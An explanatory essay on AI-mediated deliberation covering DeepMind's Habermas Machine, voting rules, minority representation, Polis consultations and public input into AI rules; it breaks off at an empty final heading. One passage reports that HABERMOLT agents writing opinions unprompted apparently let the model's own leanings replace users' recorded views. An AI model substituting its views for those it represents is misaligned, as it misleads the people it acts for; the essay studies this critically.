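# AI-mediated deliberation in which people approve statements that a machine has drafted

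## What does it mean to ratify a text that a machine has drafted?

In AI-mediated deliberation, people give their views on a question, and a language model (a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text) drafts a statement of the group's position. The people then rate the statement, rank it against others, or vote for or against it, but in the designs discussed here they do not choose its wording. Researchers have tried the method on contested questions of national policy, governments have used related tools in public consultations, and AI companies have experimented with public input into the rules their models follow.

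*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in the United Kingdom with the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In a typical case, five people consider whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write a paragraph in private, usually a position with some justification; the average length across the experiments was 65 words. A language model turns the five paragraphs into several candidates for a group statement, a short text meant to express what the participants can jointly endorse. The participants rate and rank the candidates, then write criticisms of the winner. The model produces revised versions, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the winning revision. The process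 takes about a quarter of an hour, and the participants know that an algorithm wrote the statements.

When the five rate and rank, they are ratifying, which means accepting, rejecting, rating or ranking a text that someone or something else has written. The model drafts the text that goes to participants, which means it chooses the words, the claims and what to leave out. The five do somewhat more than ratify because they also write an opinion and a critique, while participants in other designs do less.

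### The tasks in a collective decision

Making a decision as a group involves several tasks, and a machine can take over some of them and leave the rest to people. The table compares the voting-age group with two other arrangements. One is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents meet to discuss a public issue and make recommendations. The other is a website that Low, Duys and colleagues opened to the public and describe in *HABERMOLT* (2026). On it, an AI agent interviews a user, keeps notes on the user's views, and then takes part in deliberations while the user is away.

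| Task | Citizens' assembly | Voting-age group | HABERMOLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Usually the commissioning body | A language model, with researchers vetting | Whoever opens the deliberation; agents pick which to join |
| Giving opinions and reasons | Members, in speech and writing | Participants, in writing | The agent, from its notes or a fresh interview |
| Arguing with others | Members, with facilitators | Nobody | Nobody |
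| Drafting | Members and rapporteurs | A language model | The agents |
| Criticising drafts | Members, in discussion | Participants, in one written round | Users, if they edit what their agent submitted |
| Choosing among drafts | Members | Participants, from a shortlist the system selects | The agents, by ranking |
| Approving the result | Members, usually by vote | Participants | No separate step |

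Participants rarely notice the top row, the choice of question, because it is made before they take part. In the DeepMind experiments, a language model generated candidate questions from a small set of examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this gives a machine and a few designers control of the political agenda, whereas the democratic theorist Robert Dahl held that the members of an association must control what goes on its agenda. The examples ranged from horoscopes to corporate taxes, but Palomo Hernández notes that none concerned the regulation of large technology companies. The criticism is fair to the experiment but weaker against the tool because, as Palomo Hernández concedes, a council or the participants could put their own question to the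 same system.

In both automated columns, the procedure leaves out arguing with others rather than handing it to a machine. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, defend private input by arguing that people who write alone feel less social pressure and may be more candid, though they grant that trust and empathy between participants may suffer. They also exclude gathering opinions and moderating live talk from the mediator's job, so other systems or human facilitators would have to do both.

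The same researchers describe the machine's texts as proposals, open to criticism and finally to "approval or rejection by the human participants". That description makes the last rows of the table important, because if a draft is only a proposal, something the participants do must turn it into their statement. In the voting-age group they have several chances to do this. Without the paragraph at the start and the critique in the middle, a participant would only read a text and answer yes, no, or "better than that one". She could help keep a bad statement out, but she could not add a missing sentence or change the question, and she would learn what the others think only as far as the draft reports it.

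HABERMOLT shows that a system can operate without requiring people to ratify the text. Its agents write the opinions, write the candidate statements and rank them, while the human can only correct the record afterwards. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent that the site hosted, 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content, or may never have looked. Another result makes it harder to assume they were content. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase, and Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own leanings on the topic were replacing what it had recorded about each person. The site is small and its users chose to join, so the figures are weak evidence about the public at large, but they do show that a formal right to object can go almost unused.

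### Perceived legitimacy and authority

Political theorists use "deliberation" to mean an exchange of reasons among people who might change their minds. Palomo Hernández describes deliberative democracy as a theory of legitimacy centred on talk, in which a community must ground its decisions in public argument among free and equal citizens. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that the route from discussion to outcome must be traceable. By this standard, the five people in the voting-age group have partly deliberated. They gave reasons and responded to a text that blended the others' reasons, but they never answered one another.

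"Legitimacy" is the more ambiguous word, because it can mean either an attitude or what would justify that attitude. In the descriptive sense, it refers to people's beliefs about political authority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*. Perceived legitimacy, in this sense, is the degree to which people regard a decision or procedure as fair and are willing to accept it. Researchers can measure it by asking them. Authority is a text's actual claim to be followed, whatever people think of it. Philosophers have several accounts of authority, and the nearest to this usage is what the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as a normative power to place others under a duty by issuing directives. Establishing that a text has this power takes an argument, not a survey.

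In a hypothetical case of Weinberg's, a state government invites comments on healthcare and receives 15,000 in English, Spanish and Mandarin, which an AI tool condenses into a five-page report. Respondents were split over whether to favour rural clinics or urban hospitals, but the report presents them as broadly agreeing on expanding healthcare infrastructure. Many of the Spanish-language comments concerned undocumented residents' access to care, but the report files them under a general heading about affordability and omits that specific concern. Neither the respondents nor the organisers can easily detect these errors. Suppose also, though this is not part of Weinberg's case, that the state surveys the respondents and most of them call the process fair and the report acceptable. Perceived legitimacy is then high, but a legislator who cites the report as the residents' agreed view is still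 wrong, and the report lacks whatever authority it was meant to draw from their agreement.

A process can also earn respect deservedly and still lack authority, because nobody has given it any. In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups. According to Democracy Journal, the participants do not vote at the end because no political body is waiting for their judgment. Instead, they fill in surveys that record how their views have changed. A participant may think it was the fairest political discussion of their life, but the result still binds no one. Authority can also exist without respect, as when a properly enacted tax binds people who resent both the tax and the legislature.

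### Fishkin's trilemma

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls already existed, and participants often thought well of them. Designers turned to AI because of what Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. Mass participation, political equality (every person's voice or vote counts the same) and real deliberation are all attractive goals, but an institution that secures two of them tends to lose the third.

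A national referendum gives millions of people an equal vote, but with so many ballots, each voter has little reason to study the issue. An open online forum lets anyone join and argue, but the people who turn up are those with time, confidence or an organisation behind them, which makes it less equal. A deliberative poll protects equality by selecting its members at random, and it gives them good conditions for discussion. But it leaves out nearly everybody else, and they may still have to live under the resulting policy.

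Deliberation is difficult partly because it takes so long. Tessler and colleagues begin with the reform of the rules for allocating donor kidneys in the United States, which took twenty years and many rounds of consultation among patients, experts and advocates. Doctors and patient groups praised the resulting formula, which weighs ten variables. A language model could shorten at least one part of such work. No human mediator could read a thousand paragraphs and write a statement that takes account of all of them, but a model with enough capacity could process them at once. Its use at that scale is still largely untested, since the DeepMind experiments involved groups of no more than five.

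Even if the promise holds, only the mediator gets faster. Low and colleagues raise this objection to all AI mediators, because people must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so human attention sets the limit. Their solution was to send agents in people's place. A less drastic one is to ask less of each person, and rating a finished text is among the quickest tasks in the table. This is how the trilemma leads designers towards ratification. A hundred thousand people can each cast an equal vote on the same paragraph, which serves participation and equality well, but they deliberate less, and deliberation is the goal that large votes have always served worst.

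### Estimating a fact and settling a rule

The same pressure applies to value specifications, the written accounts of how an AI model should behave that companies publish under names such as "constitution" or "model specification". One such document affects people in many countries, far more than could sit on a drafting committee. Weinberg counts Anthropic's experiments with public input into such a constitution among the field's promising but early efforts. The companies also have language models that can write hundreds of plausible rules, and they can train a reward model, which predicts how much a given person would like a given text. If the predictions are good enough, it is reasonable to wonder why anyone should still ask the person.

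The answer depends on what the person was there to do. AI developers have long relied on people for labels, that is, judgments about examples that serve to train or test a model. Many labels estimate a fact. A radiologist who marks a scan as showing a tumour is right or wrong, and a biopsy can tell which. Here the radiologist works as an instrument, and if a model reads scans more accurately, nothing about the label itself requires a human to supply it. (There may be other reasons to keep one, such as having somebody to hold responsible.)

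When the residents of a street vote on its speed limit, facts such as how many crashes happen at each speed bear on their choice, and a model may estimate these more accurately than they can. A good enough model could also predict how they would vote. But the new limit doesn't exist until the vote sets it. Even a perfect forecast of the vote would leave the street without a new rule until somebody with the right to adopt one did so, much as a landlord who is certain that a tenant will sign still needs the signature.

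Preferences are facts that a model can predict, so it is easy to mistake an accurate prediction for a person's agreement. Low and colleagues cite earlier work that sets a formal target for a digital representative, which is to bring the group to the same outcome as the human it represents would have. That is a sensible standard of accuracy, but meeting it does not show that the human has agreed to anything. Palomo Hernández, drawing on the philosopher John Tasioulas, also objects that prediction takes people's preferences as given, while deliberation is supposed to leave room for asking what those preferences ought to be. A defender of prediction could reply that a better model would forecast the views people would reach after reflection. It might, and the forecast would then be more useful, but people would still not have approved it.

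How much this matters depends on an older dispute among theorists, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about whether the legitimacy of a democratic decision rests on the procedure alone or also on the quality of what people decide. Someone who cared only about quality could treat public approval of a value specification as one piece of evidence that the rules are good, and could drop it once better evidence was available. For someone who thinks procedure matters in itself, the approval is part of what makes the rules legitimate, so even an accurate specification would need it.

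Specifications mix questions of fact with questions that people have to settle, sometimes within one sentence. One example is a rule that a model should refuse requests likely to cause serious harm. Whether a particular answer is likely to cause a particular injury is a question of fact, and a better model can improve on a human's guess. But people have to decide how much risk to strangers is worth accepting so that an honest user gets an answer. A machine can draft the sentence that sets that level of risk, but it has no standing to adopt it.

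## How does the Habermas Machine work, and what does it leave to participants?

The Habermas Machine uses predicted votes to choose which draft statements a group sees. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank a batch of drafts, and the software counts those predictions as ballots to pick a winner. Participants see only the winning draft from each batch, and they rank these winners themselves.

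### From five opinions to one statement

A session covers three questions in about an hour. Participants rate their positions on all three before they start and again at the end. In between, they follow the procedure from the voting-age example for each question. With the machine's own steps included, it runs as follows:

1. Each participant writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private.
2. A generative model writes sixteen candidate statements from the opinions. It is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).
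3. A much smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts from each participant's opinion how that person would rank the sixteen candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings and keeps one winner. It repeats the drafting and the simulated election until it has a shortlist.
5. The participants rate how far they agree with each statement on the shortlist and how good its argument is. Then they rank the statements, and the software works out the group's winner.
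6. Each participant writes a critique of the winner, again in private.
7. The generative model writes new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. More simulated elections produce a new shortlist, which the participants rate and rank.
8. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner, and answer a short survey about whether their views have changed.

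A group of five spends about 15 minutes on each question, or roughly 1.25 person-hours per statement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the shortlist as four statements. The model writes sixteen candidates for each of these, so participants read four of the 64 drafts it produces at each stage.

Tessler and colleagues trained both models on earlier sessions with 2,473 participants. For the generative model, they collected statements that participants had rated highly and trained the model to write more like them. They did this three times, each time with new participants, according to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials. For the reward model, they broke each participant's ranking into pairs, so that someone who ranked A above B above C had made three comparisons.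 They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If draft A has the score r(A) for a given person and draft B has the score r(B), the predicted probability that this person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that people made.

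The first election therefore uses inferred preferences. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts the Habermas Machine in this respect with systems that ask people for their preferences directly. Participants later rank the shortlisted drafts themselves, but this can correct a bad prediction only within the shortlist. If the reward model misjudges a participant's views, it may help eliminate the draft she would have liked best, and she'll never know that the draft existed. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may affect some people more than others. Language models can be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language, so the group's statement could favour people whose views are easier to predict.

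When the model drafts statements, it can also add ideas that no participant had. *habermas machine* describes a session in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The statement that won the first ranking was mainly against compulsion, and it proposed that the government invest in voluntary ways of raising turnout, which none of the five had suggested. The revisions after the critique round changed only small details. The participants had the chance to reject the proposal or object to it, and perhaps they thought it was a good idea.

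### How the votes are counted

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose that the group discussing the voting age has three drafts. Draft A would lower the age to 16 for all elections, draft B would lower it for local elections only, and draft C would keep it at 18. Two people rank them A, B, C. Two others rank them C, B, A. The fifth ranks them B, A, C. If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last. The pairwise comparisons give a different result:

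| Comparison | Votes for the first draft | Votes for the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 |

B beats both A and C, though only one person ranks it first. The two people who want to keep the age at 18 prefer B to A, and the two who want to lower the age everywhere prefer B to C. Voting theorists call a candidate that beats every rival one-on-one a Condorcet winner. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) includes the result that, when there is a Condorcet winner, the Schulze method elects only that candidate.

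Sometimes there isn't one. Take seven people, of whom three rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Now A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so the majorities form a cycle. The Schulze method, which Markus Schulze sets out in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), resolves it by counting indirect victories as well. A chain of victories is as strong as its weakest link, measured by the votes on the winning side. A beats C indirectly, through B, and both links have five votes, so this chain has a strength of five. C's direct victory over A has a strength of only four. A therefore ranks above C. It also ranks above B, because its direct victory has five votes and B's only route back to A runs through that same four-vote link. A wins, and in effect the method has set aside the narrowest of the three majorities. (With five people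 and three drafts, a cycle always ends in a tie for first place, because at least two of the three victories must be by 3 to 2. Some further tie-break then has to decide.)

Tessler and colleagues also wanted a voting rule that could handle near-identical drafts, because a language model that writes sixteen statements from the same five opinions is likely to produce several. If only first choices counted, those drafts would split their supporters' votes, and a less popular draft could win. The Schulze method is independent of clones, which means that adding a copy of a draft neither helps nor hurts the other drafts, provided everyone ranks the copy next to the original.

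However, the method lets a bare majority choose the winner. Suppose the fifth person in the voting-age group changes her ranking to A, B, C. Draft A now beats both rivals by 3 to 2 and wins, although two of the five people like it least. Chooi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong rule for finding common ground. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the insulting statement wins.

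One proposed standard, the proportional veto core, lets a coalition block drafts in proportion to its size. A coalition with 40 per cent of the members can block a draft if all of them prefer more than 60 per cent of the available drafts to it. In the changed example, the two people who rank A last prefer both of the other drafts, two thirds of the total, so they can block A. The other three can block C in the same way. That leaves only B, which most people would probably recognise as the compromise.

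To test how much the choice of voting rule matters, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 people with different backgrounds and rank 100 statements on each of several political topics. They gave each rule a random sample of 20 of these people and 20 statements. They measured how far the winning statement fell short of the veto standard for all 100 people, with zero meaning that no coalition could block it. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for a rule built around vetoes, 0.0108 for the Schulze method and 0.0609 for a statement picked at random. At least for simulated voters, the Schulze method was much better than chance at finding common ground, and the veto rule was better still. Choosing between the two rules means deciding how much protection a minority should have, and Palomo Hernández argues that technical choices like this one build a particular idea of deliberation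 into the machine.

### Comparison with human mediators

In the study's best-known result, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher. Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. In each round, the other members saw one statement by their mediator and one by the machine. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus when the group preferred their statement, but they were not professionals.

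This is a modest lead, and the mediators worked under some handicaps. Each of them wrote a single statement, whereas the machine's entry was chosen through a simulated election. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average against 105, and length affected the ratings, though the machine still led on personal agreement after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators had no critique phase, so the experiment did not test how well a person could revise a statement after hearing objections. A skilled facilitator might do much better if given the chance to revise.

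A panel of 155 people who had not taken part judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion than the mediators' statements. The panel saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So the machine's advantage may come partly from better writing.

The researchers also tested versions of the machine with parts missing, and in their 2026 paper Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the groups' high endorsement to the simulated election. The simulations by Chooi and colleagues suggest why an election might help. They made all the voters conservative and asked a language model to write a common-ground statement on abortion from a sample of the voters' opinions. On their measure, where lower is better, the model's statements scored 0.2313, worse than randomly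 chosen statements (0.1751). The veto-based rule, which only had to choose among existing statements, scored 0.0013. Without an election, a model may write what would suit the general population rather than the group at hand.

### What the critiques contribute

Across three cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of their final choices. This result is hard to interpret by itself, because people may prefer whatever they saw last, or value a statement more after working on it.

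Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but only one of two versions of the machine received them before drafting. Participants then rated and ranked statements from both versions. They ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for length.

This is good evidence that critiques contain information that the opinions don't, and that the machine can use it. This makes sense because someone writing about the voting age can't foresee every way a draft might misstate her view, and she may only discover that a condition matters to her when she reads a statement that leaves it out.

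Everyone in the experiment wrote a critique, so it can't show whether having the chance to object makes people more willing to accept the result. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same revised statements without writing about the first ones. Some people might accept a revised statement because they believe the machine used their critiques, even if it ignored them all.

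The experiment also didn't compare participants' critiques with ones a model had written on their behalf, which would be easy to produce, so it leaves open whether the critiques need to come from people. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) ran their own version of the Habermas Machine in which a model wrote each person's critique from that person's opinion. If such critiques improved the ratings as much as human ones, the case for asking people would have to rest on their right to object rather than on the quality of the text, as with the residents' vote on the speed limit.

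### Do groups agree more afterwards?

Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60. Between surveys taken before and after deliberation, agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts, or about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can move the score by 40 points, so an eight-point rise is about what would result if one person in every five groups joined the majority. The share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first cohort.

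Participants reported no change of view in 60 per cent of rounds, and a shift towards the group's opinion in 30 per cent. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. Many people seem to have accepted the machine's text as a better account of what they already thought, so they could endorse it without being persuaded to change their view.

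The researchers tested whether people would converge just by learning what others thought. They had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions, with no group statement, and agreement within the groups did not change. Something about reading a joint statement therefore appears to matter. Who writes it may not matter much, since in an exploratory analysis views also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

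The people in the comparison groups read one another's paragraphs in silence and could not ask questions or reply, so this comparison doesn't show that the machine does better than conversation. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports on groups that worked together live on dividing money between charities. Their average consensus scores rose by 17 to 28 points with three newer language models as facilitators, and in a second study they rose by 29 points in groups with no facilitation strategy. The task and scale differ from DeepMind's, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable, but these figures suggest that live groups can reach agreement without any special method of mediation.

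### Minority views

More agreement is less welcome if it comes from ignoring the people who disagree. In about 77 per cent of rounds in the main cohorts, the group was divided at the start, so the researchers could examine how much weight each side received in the group statement. They used a separate model to turn every opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they treated these numbers as coordinates, drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes", and located each text along it. They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best accounted for the group statement's position.

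On average the minority made up 29 per cent of a group, and its opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the revised statements the weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement tends to suit the majority, so the minority objects and the revision takes more account of its views. Participants still preferred the revisions overall, so the extra weight doesn't seem to have reduced support for the statements much.

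The participants themselves tended to move towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent, so a minority could receive more space in the text while losing members. The researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group had read and how far it moved towards the majority, which counts against the simplest explanation, that repetition wore people down.

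The measure is fairly coarse. Participants' positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with the positions they gave in the survey, so it captures the general direction of a text but misses a lot, including whether a particular reason survived. The faulty healthcare report in Weinberg's example might have scored well. The weights are also averages over many groups, and as Chooi and colleagues point out, an average guarantees nothing to the minority in any one group.

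Results from larger groups are less encouraging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which language models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. Every model was worse at representing the opinions of people who said they thought they held a minority view. The test had no simulated election or critique round, so the finding doesn't contradict DeepMind's, but the proportional weights in groups of five may not carry over to a thousand people.

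### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most earlier participants had come from an online recruitment platform. For the last experiment, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, without first hearing the expert evidence that citizens' assemblies normally begin with.

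Endorsement of the statements was about as high as before, and agreement within groups rose again. Every group had the same questions, so the researchers could also look for changes in opinion across the whole assembly, and they found some evidence of change on five questions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51 per cent. There were weaker signs of growing support for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

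The model's own political leanings may have pushed people in these directions. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is partly reassuring, but the test only considered which way statements leaned, so it would not detect subtler influences, such as which arguments a statement includes or which compromise it suggests.

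The assembly came closer than the other experiments to a real public consultation, but it had no power to decide anything. Its members, like everyone else in the study, only told the researchers whether they endorsed a statement. The results also don't show how long that endorsement lasts, because participants gave their final positions straight after deliberating. Agreeing with a paragraph about the minimum wage at the end of an online session is easier than going along with the policy a year later, when it has begun to cost somebody money. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues treat long-term acceptance as an open question and suggest that it might depend on trust between people, which private, written deliberation does little to build.

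### Newer models and larger groups

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and a current model would probably write better drafts, but newer general-purpose models might not improve every part of the machine. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and more recent model, to predict how participants would rank statements, it did significantly worse than the small reward model they had trained for the purpose. *habermas machine* notes that this tested Gemini's predictions and not its writing. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now out of date too, so the result mainly shows that data about real people's choices can matter more than a model's size.

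More recent attempts to improve on the machine have used models as judges. Blair and Larson build a statement a few words at a time and at each step keep the versions that best suit the least satisfied participant. They scored the results by how unlikely a model rated the text when given that participant's opinion, so lower scores are better. On three questions from DeepMind's data, their best method averaged 2.87. A version of the Habermas Machine built from a newer model averaged 9.67, and DeepMind's original statements averaged 15.69.

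The new method searched for low scores on the same measure that Blair and Larson then used to compare the systems, which may explain part of the large gap. The same model also wrote and scored the new method's statements, and Blair and Larson acknowledge that the original machine may have done badly because its text came from a different model. In a separate check with 42 people, they found that this kind of score matched their ratings only loosely. Researchers would need to ask participants whether they prefer the new statements, because these scores can't establish that.

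Larger groups would change what participants are approving. Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement written for a very large group to endorse could be short and bland, and hard to check against a thousand opinions. They suggest dividing a thousand residents into a hundred tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make mistakes easier to trace. But only the first round of drafts would come directly from what people had written. After that, the machine would be looking for agreement among its own statements.

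## What do people approve in large consultations, including those on rules for AI models?

Large consultations usually ask people to vote on single sentences, many of them written by other participants. Someone else then turns the results into a report or a set of rules. The best-known tool of this kind is Polis, open-source software from 2012 that gained attention a few years later when Taiwan's Sunflower Movement used it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis consultations, which ranged from small local exercises to one with more than 33,000 participants, run by a German political movement.

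### Votes on single sentences

The organiser opens a Polis consultation with some statements about the topic. A participant sees them one at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. She can also write statements of up to 140 characters, which other participants see if the organiser approves them, but she can't reply to anyone. In Gelauff's data, a typical first visit lasted about four minutes and produced 28 votes. Only 16 per cent of participants wrote a statement, so most people just voted on what others had written.

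As votes arrive, the software sorts people into groups that vote alike and looks for statements with support across the groups. Suppose that six residents vote on three statements about their town:

| Resident | Build flats on the old car park | Keep the town centre as it is | Open the riverfront to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 2 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 3 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
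| 4 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| 5 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| 6 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

If an agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, each resident becomes a point with one coordinate per statement. Residents 1 and 2 are at (1, −1, 1), residents 3 and 4 at (1, −1, −1), and residents 5 and 6 at (−1, 1, 1). The distance is 2 between the first and second pairs, about 2.8 between the first and third, and about 3.5 between the second and third.

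Real consultations have hundreds of statements, and most people vote on only some of them. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes how Polis groups people despite the missing votes. Polis replaces each missing vote with the average for that statement, then uses principal component analysis to project the points onto a flat map while keeping as much of their spread as possible. The six residents have only three voting patterns between them, and three points always fit on a flat map, so the projection loses nothing in their case. Polis then applies k-means clustering, which places a set number of centres so that people are as close as possible to the nearest one. With two centres, residents 1 to 4 form one group and residents 5 and 6 the other.

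The software can now pick out the statements that distinguish a group, because its members are much likelier than everyone else to vote a certain way on them. It can also look for what *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* calls group-informed consensus, a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. To estimate the probability that a group's members agree with a statement, Polis adds one to the number who agreed and two to the number who voted, so that a handful of votes can't produce a certainty. All four members of the larger group agree with building flats, which gives (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 5/6. Neither member of the smaller group does, which gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 1/4. Multiplying the two produces a score for the statement:

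| Statement | Overall agreement | Larger group | Smaller group | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build flats | 4 of 6 | 5/6 | 1/4 | 0.21 |
| Keep the centre | 2 of 6 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 0.13 |
| Open the riverfront | 4 of 6 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 0.38 |

The flats and the riverfront each have four supporters, but the riverfront scores almost twice as high because its supporters come from both groups. Still, only half of the larger group wants it, so a statement can top this ranking without a majority in every group.

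The scores also depend on the number of groups. If the software separated residents 1 and 2 from residents 3 and 4, as their votes would justify, the riverfront would lose its lead over the flats and both would score 0.14. Polis wouldn't do this for six people, because it allows only two groups in very small consultations. It allows at most five in large ones. Three quarters of the consultations for which Gelauff had the number of groups reported exactly two.

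Each time Polis updates the opinion groups, it starts from the previous grouping, so the result can depend on the order in which people voted. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 consultations, usually upward. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* raises more basic doubts, since principal component analysis isn't designed for agree-or-disagree votes and k-means isn't obviously the right way to make sense of a debate. These problems don't affect the vote counts. But reports often lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public, and a different reasonable calculation might have given a different number.

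### Which sentences reach the voters

Organisers write a median of 23 statements before a consultation opens, and these make up about 18 per cent of all statements by the end of a typical consultation. Organisers also decide which of the participants' statements others will see, and across Gelauff's collection they rejected about 45 per cent. A few large consultations account for much of this rejection, and the rate in a typical consultation was lower. Polis doesn't tell people whether the organiser has accepted their statement.

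Many of these rejections were probably reasonable, because open websites attract duplicates and abuse. Gelauff also looked at statements that organisers removed after people had voted on them. These drew less agreement than other statements in the same consultation, mainly because more people passed, not because more disagreed. That pattern fits the removal of confusing or irrelevant statements better than the suppression of unpopular ones. Organisers could still have suppressed particular statements, and there are no votes to examine for statements they rejected before voting.

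Because nobody votes on everything in a large consultation, the software also has to choose which statement each person sees next. For most of the period since 2018, it has drawn statements at random with weights given by this formula:

weight = [(1 − p) × (1 + E) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a and p are the estimated shares of voters who agree and who pass, E measures how strongly the statement separates the groups, and S is the number of votes it has received. The last term gives new statements a boost that fades as votes come in. The formula rewards agreement but not disagreement. Of two statements with ten votes each and the same E, one that everybody liked has 121 times the weight of one that everybody disliked. This saves participants from reading a lot of bad ideas. It may also hide a good but unfamiliar idea if its first few readers happen to dislike it. (From March 2025 to July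 2026, a bug made the software ignore the formula and treat all statements alike.)

### What a language model adds

Polis produces a long list of statements with their vote counts and a map of the groups. Somebody still has to read and explain the list, and organisers now use language models mainly for this. A model can suggest topics, sort the statements into them, and summarise each topic. Small and colleagues, who include developers of Polis, explored these uses in 2023. According to *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), they argued that language models could help deliberation grow by grouping and summarising public input, but warned of bias, misrepresentation and too much interpretive power held by too few people.

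The summary is a new text, usually written after voting has ended. This is the main difference from the Habermas Machine, whose participants rank and criticise the group statement itself. Polis participants read and vote on single sentences of at most 140 characters, usually from an organiser or another participant, without knowing which other sentences will appear beside them in the summary.

Combining sentences can change what people have approved. Four of the six residents want the flats, and four want the riverfront opened. A summary could accurately state that each proposal has majority support. But if the writer combines them into "residents want a town centre with new flats and a public riverfront", only residents 1 and 2 would agree with the whole sentence, and the other four would each reject half of it. A human or machine writer could avoid this error by giving the two figures separately,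 and a vote on the finished summary could catch it.

Summaries also suggest how important each topic is, which the votes hardly measure. Someone who agrees with thirty statements has not said which two matter most to her. If a summary opens with parks and mentions addiction treatment near the end, the order may reflect how many statements each topic attracted, how strongly people agreed, or which topic was easier to write about.

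Such summaries are increasingly used, but researchers have tested them relatively little. In the test on tariffs and AI described earlier, every model represented people in the minority less well. In a randomised trial that Gelauff describes, Venkat showed a nationally representative sample Polis's own summary and summaries from two other algorithms. People felt better represented by one based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by Polis's. So it is still unclear how to select statements for a summary, even before a language model paraphrases them.

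### Bowling Green, Kentucky

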